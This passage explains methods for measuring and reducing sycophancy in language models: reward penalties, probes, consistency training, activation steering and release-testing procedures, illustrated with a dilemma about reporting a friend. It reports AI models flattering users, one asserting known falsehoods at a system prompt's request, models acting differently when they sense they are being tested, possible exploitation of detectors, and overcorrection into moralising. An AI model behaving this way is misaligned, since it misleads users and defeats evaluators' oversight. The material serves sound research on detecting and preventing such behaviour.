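λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, tuning already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the two-answer version of Dana's dilemma, 60% of raters prefer "report". If we treat the user's preference for reporting as false for the sake of the arithmetic, then m₁ is 1.5^β and m₀ is 1, so λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.405, for any β. The penalty cancels the reward gap, and the model still gives each answer half the time. Without the penalty, the model would answer "report" 98% of the time at β = 10.

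When answers of the same kind have different scores, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example with a few very high-scoring corrections, agreeing answers scored 0.9 points higher than corrections on average. The formula gives a penalty of only about 0.6 at β = 0.5 and none at β = 1, where those few corrections already reduce agreement.

The penalty takes the same amount off the reward for every agreeing answer, so tuning can still favour the clearer or kinder ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the model tuned with the penalty stays closest to the ordinary tuned model. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so if the model agreed with 80% of false claims before tuning, it will still do so afterwards.

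Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement constant. Agreement on individual prompts can still drift. Suppose β is 1 and the model starts evenly split on two prompts. Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on the first and have no preference on the second. A shared penalty of about 0.2 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 55% on the first prompt and falls to 45% on the second.

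Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They point out that a developer who can reliably detect agreement can easily reduce sycophancy by penalising that agreement, and that the harder question is whether the other benefits of tuning survive. The detector is also a weak point, because it has to tell a neutral answer from a soft endorsement, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit its mistakes.

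### A detector inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from a reward model's score. To compute the penalty, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. They trained it on the reward model's activity as the model scored answers labelled sycophantic or not. They weighted the penalty so that it typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

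In the test, a user asked for feedback on a poem and said they really liked or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was warmer than feedback to a user who had given no opinion. The researchers sampled up to 32 answers per request and kept the one with the highest reward. Across 300 poems, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion as the number of samples grew when they used the ordinary reward, and less when they used the penalised reward. They did not tune a model on the penalised reward. They warn that probes can be brittle and that many leading models have no public reward model to probe.

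Such a probe could favour one side of a moral question. To show that their probe works, Papadatos and Freedman analyse an answer about whether to stick to your true values or adapt them to reduce conflict. The words "authenticity" and "integrity" were among those that scored lowest for sycophancy. This is a single example, but a penalty that is lower for talk of integrity might push a model toward telling Dana to report, whatever the user thinks.

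The penalty of Shapira and colleagues has a different problem with ethics scenarios. It applies only where the user's view is false, and nobody can establish that in Dana's case. Penalising agreement with every user would train the model to resist people who are right.

In principle, the same formula could block preference capture. A would then mark answers that recommend reporting when the user states no view, and the penalty would hold their share at its level before tuning. The team would in effect be ignoring its own ratings on this question. That choice may be right for some contested questions, but the penalty preserves whatever the original model said, and there is no more reason to think its advice to keep quiet is correct than to think the advice to report is.

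### Changing the training data

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples in which the correct answer does not depend on the user's opinion. Wei and colleagues made an early attempt at this in 2023, using synthetic examples. According to Papadatos and Freedman, this reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions about language research, the subject of the training examples, but did not reduce it on questions about politics or philosophy. Training a model to resist users' opinions on one subject might therefore not make it less sycophantic on others.

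Removing bad examples works only if a limited number of examples cause the problem, and filtering OLMo 3's preference data hardly helped. Blank and colleagues instead recommend making sure the models writing the chosen answers are about as sycophantic as those writing the rejected ones, for example by having a judge select answers from a large pool of models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether raters favour responses that agree with claims that need correcting, and rebalancing the data if they do. On contested moral questions, no one can say which claims need correcting, but developers could at least measure how strongly their ratings favour agreement.

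Changes to preference data also come late in training. Models are often sycophantic by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so *Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that developers should start with the pretraining and SFT data. A team tuning someone else's model usually can't change that data.

### Training the model to ignore an opinion

Consistency training doesn't require a label for the right answer, so it is more promising for moral questions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a question. They then add a misleading cue to the question, such as a user's preference for a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer.

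They tested two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses SFT to make the model give the same answer to both prompts. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal activity more similar on the text the two prompts share. For comparison, they tried DPO, with the answer to the plain question as the chosen answer, and SFT on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer a user had suggested.

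| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO | SFT on older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

BCT made every model less sycophantic, though Gemini, already the least sycophantic, improved by only about 3 points. BCT changed scores on a general knowledge test by less than 2 points in either direction. Training on the older answers hurt Gemini's knowledge score much more, lowering it from 90.3% to 66.4%. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

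All these questions had correct answers, but the method doesn't require them. For Dana's dilemma, the team could record the model's answer to a neutrally worded question and train it to give the same advice to users on either side. The added text should contain only an opinion. If it also included the fact that the friend had already confessed, the model would learn to ignore relevant information.

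Consistency training would do nothing about preference capture and could make it harder to notice. If the testers' ratings have already moved the neutral answer from "keep quiet" to "report", the training would teach the model to recommend reporting to everyone, including users who object. To avoid this, the team could use the original version's neutral answers as targets. Those answers would be somewhat out of date, but probably much less so than GPT-3.5's were for Gemini.

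### Adjusting the model's internal activity

Some researchers try to reduce sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity directly. Lambert describes persona vectors, introduced in 2025, which are directions in that activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. Developers can find a vector automatically from a written description of the trait, then subtract it while the model answers. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning. The model should then learn less of the trait, because it doesn't have to become as sycophantic itself to fit the training data.

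In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge also reduced sycophancy. Selected roles had 68% of the effect of a vector made specifically for sycophancy in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. With the sceptic and judge vectors, the models still got all 16 test facts right, but this check was small, and the effect on general ability is unknown. The strength of the adjustment also has to be set separately for each task. Earlier results were less consistent. Papadatos and Freedman describe a study of two Llama 2 models in which both adding and subtracting a sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy.

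Other methods change only part of the model or train it away from bad answers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features, to find the neurons most involved in sycophancy, then fine-tunes only those neurons. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers while preserving others. Irpan and colleagues had tried a related unlearning method but dropped it because it didn't work well on their tests, even after much tuning.

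A team could try to build a vector for "puts honesty before loyalty" and use it to reduce preference capture. The team would first have to decide how much weight to give honesty, because the method can't determine that.

### When the model resists users who are right

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on many sycophancy tests, but it would be a poor adviser because users often know things the model doesn't. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its mind for good reasons. Irpan and colleagues' results can't show whether their method does this, because the users in their training and tests always preferred a wrong answer.

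A little arithmetic shows how a sycophancy score can hide this cost. Suppose a model is right on a share c of questions. When users object, it gives up right answers at a rate a and corrects wrong ones at a rate k. The objections change its accuracy by

(1 − c) · k − c · a

If a model's initial answers are right 80% of the time, and in response to objections it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 50% of its wrong ones, objections raise its accuracy by 2 percentage points. If training against sycophancy then cuts those two rates to 2% and 5%, the model abandons right answers only a fifth as often, but objections now lower its accuracy by 0.6 points.

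*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction are closely linked, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, they are no longer closely linked, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. The paper recommends that tests allow full replies and report both how often models correct their mistakes and how often they give in.

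The wording of an instruction matters too. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better. It brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. The method requires no retraining, but it wouldn't reveal preference capture, because a captured model would tell Dana to report under either assumption.

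Overcorrection can also affect tone. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that developers should reward disagreement when it is warranted without making models less supportive. In Dana's case, a model can tell her that reporting a friend is painful and still give her its honest view.

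Moral questions without agreed answers need a different test of overcorrection. The team can add a relevant fact to a scenario, such as that the friend has already repaid the money, and check whether the model reconsiders. It should reconsider more readily than when a user only states an opinion.

### Written principles as a check

A written standard, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, gives the team something besides its own opinions to judge the model against. It is independent of the testers only if they did not write it and can't revise it whenever they dislike an answer. It still reflects the views of the people who wrote it. They are usually company employees, but they don't have to be, as the experiment with principles written by the public shows.

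Written principles also don't remove raters from the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, says that the company trains the model toward the values in the constitution. It also says that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models by choosing between answers.

An automated judge that applies the principles can add its own bias, as the Gemma model did when it applied Anthropic's constitution. The "user-centricity" rubric that Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". If the user is the friend who padded the expense claims, that rubric favours deferring to them, even though they have the most to gain from silence.

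The judge model has the most freedom where the principles are vague. Under "Be honest and caring", a model shouldn't lie to Dana, but the principle doesn't determine whether Dana should report her friend. To find such gaps, the team could ask two judge models from different companies and several outside people to apply the same principles to the same pairs of answers. If they often disagree, the principles probably don't settle the question, and the team shouldn't present the judge's choice as what the principles require.

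### What companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's main pre-release test of behaviour is an automated audit. Another model conducts about 4,100 investigations of each model being tested, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. The investigating model can play the user, invent tools and restart conversations. A judge model then scores the results on several dozen traits. For Mythos 5.1, the judge was the earlier Mythos 5, which might share some of the newer model's tendencies.

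Anthropic says that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on which scenarios the audit includes. This suits measuring drift, which involves comparing versions of a model. The company also cautions that the scenarios don't match the mix of real conversations, that most are in English, and that few are very long. Such an audit could easily miss flattery that builds up over weeks of conversation.

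The card reports a related weakness in Mythos 5.1. The model was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low. The model was deferring to the system prompt's author, who is often not the user, so a test that varies only the user's opinion would miss this weakness.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training, and stated that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Tests built after training are useful because developers can't have trained the model on them.

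Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers at Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during the audit, and a judge model flagged 43% of transcripts as cases where awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card includes very little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If awareness makes models more careful, a sycophancy test could understate how much they flatter ordinary users.

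### A release procedure for the five testers

The team can combine these lessons with the measures described earlier. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, but each step addresses a known problem.

1. People outside the team write a large set of scenarios. Before tuning starts, the testers and an outside panel answer all of them. Someone outside the team then locks away the scenarios and answers, and none of them enters the training data.
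2. The team saves the original model as the fixed reference version. It agrees in writing how much drift it will accept and who can stop a release.
3. When a version is ready, the person holding the scenarios draws an unused batch at random and runs both the original and the new version on it.
4. If the new version exceeds a limit, the team does not release it.
5. After a release, the team keeps the last version that passed ready for use.

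The testers have to see the scenarios once, since the comparison needs their answers. But they don't know which scenarios will count, and they never see the model's answers to them. The team needs separate limits for the different faults, because a model can pass one test by behaving in a way that fails another. The limits in this table are invented.

| What the team compares | Fault it can reveal | Example limit |
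|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the testers and with the panel, no view stated | Preference capture | Tester-specific change below 10 points |
| Advice to users with opposite opinions | Sycophancy | Gap between them grows by less than 5 points |
| Advice before and after a relevant new fact | Overcorrection | Model reconsiders no more than 5 points less often |

Test scenarios should include users who don't welcome disagreement. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% with such users and 14.0% with users who were open to being challenged. If all the test users are open-minded, the results will understate how sycophantic the model is with many real users.

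A limit is useful only if the test is large enough to show whether a version meets it. In the earlier example with 200 scenarios, the tester-specific change was 9 points, just under the limit of 10. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 18 points, so the true change could be well over the limit. The team could require the whole interval to lie below 10 points. If answers moved about as often as in that example, the test would need about 330 scenarios to give a version with no tester-specific change an 80% chance of passing. With a limit of 5 points, it would need about 1,300. Few small teams could run that many every week, so a small team might save the sealed scenarios for versions it means to release.

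The team should always compare a new version with the original model, not with last week's. Otherwise, a limit of 5 points of drift a week would allow 30 points in six weeks without a failed test.

A company may want the model to move toward the testers' views, for example because it hired them to apply its own policy. It can set a higher limit on drift for those questions in advance and explain why. If it raises the limit only after seeing the result, the limit no longer constrains drift.

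To prepare for a rollback, the team should also put its fallback version through the same tests, since a restored model can be sycophantic too, as OpenAI's was in April 2025. Users may also continue old conversations with the restored or replacement model. Anthropic has tested whether newer models can recover when they continue conversations that older ones handled badly, and the team could do the same with conversations full of flattery. The team should keep the ratings that produced the withdrawn version out of the next training round until it knows why that version failed, or it may train the same fault into the replacement.
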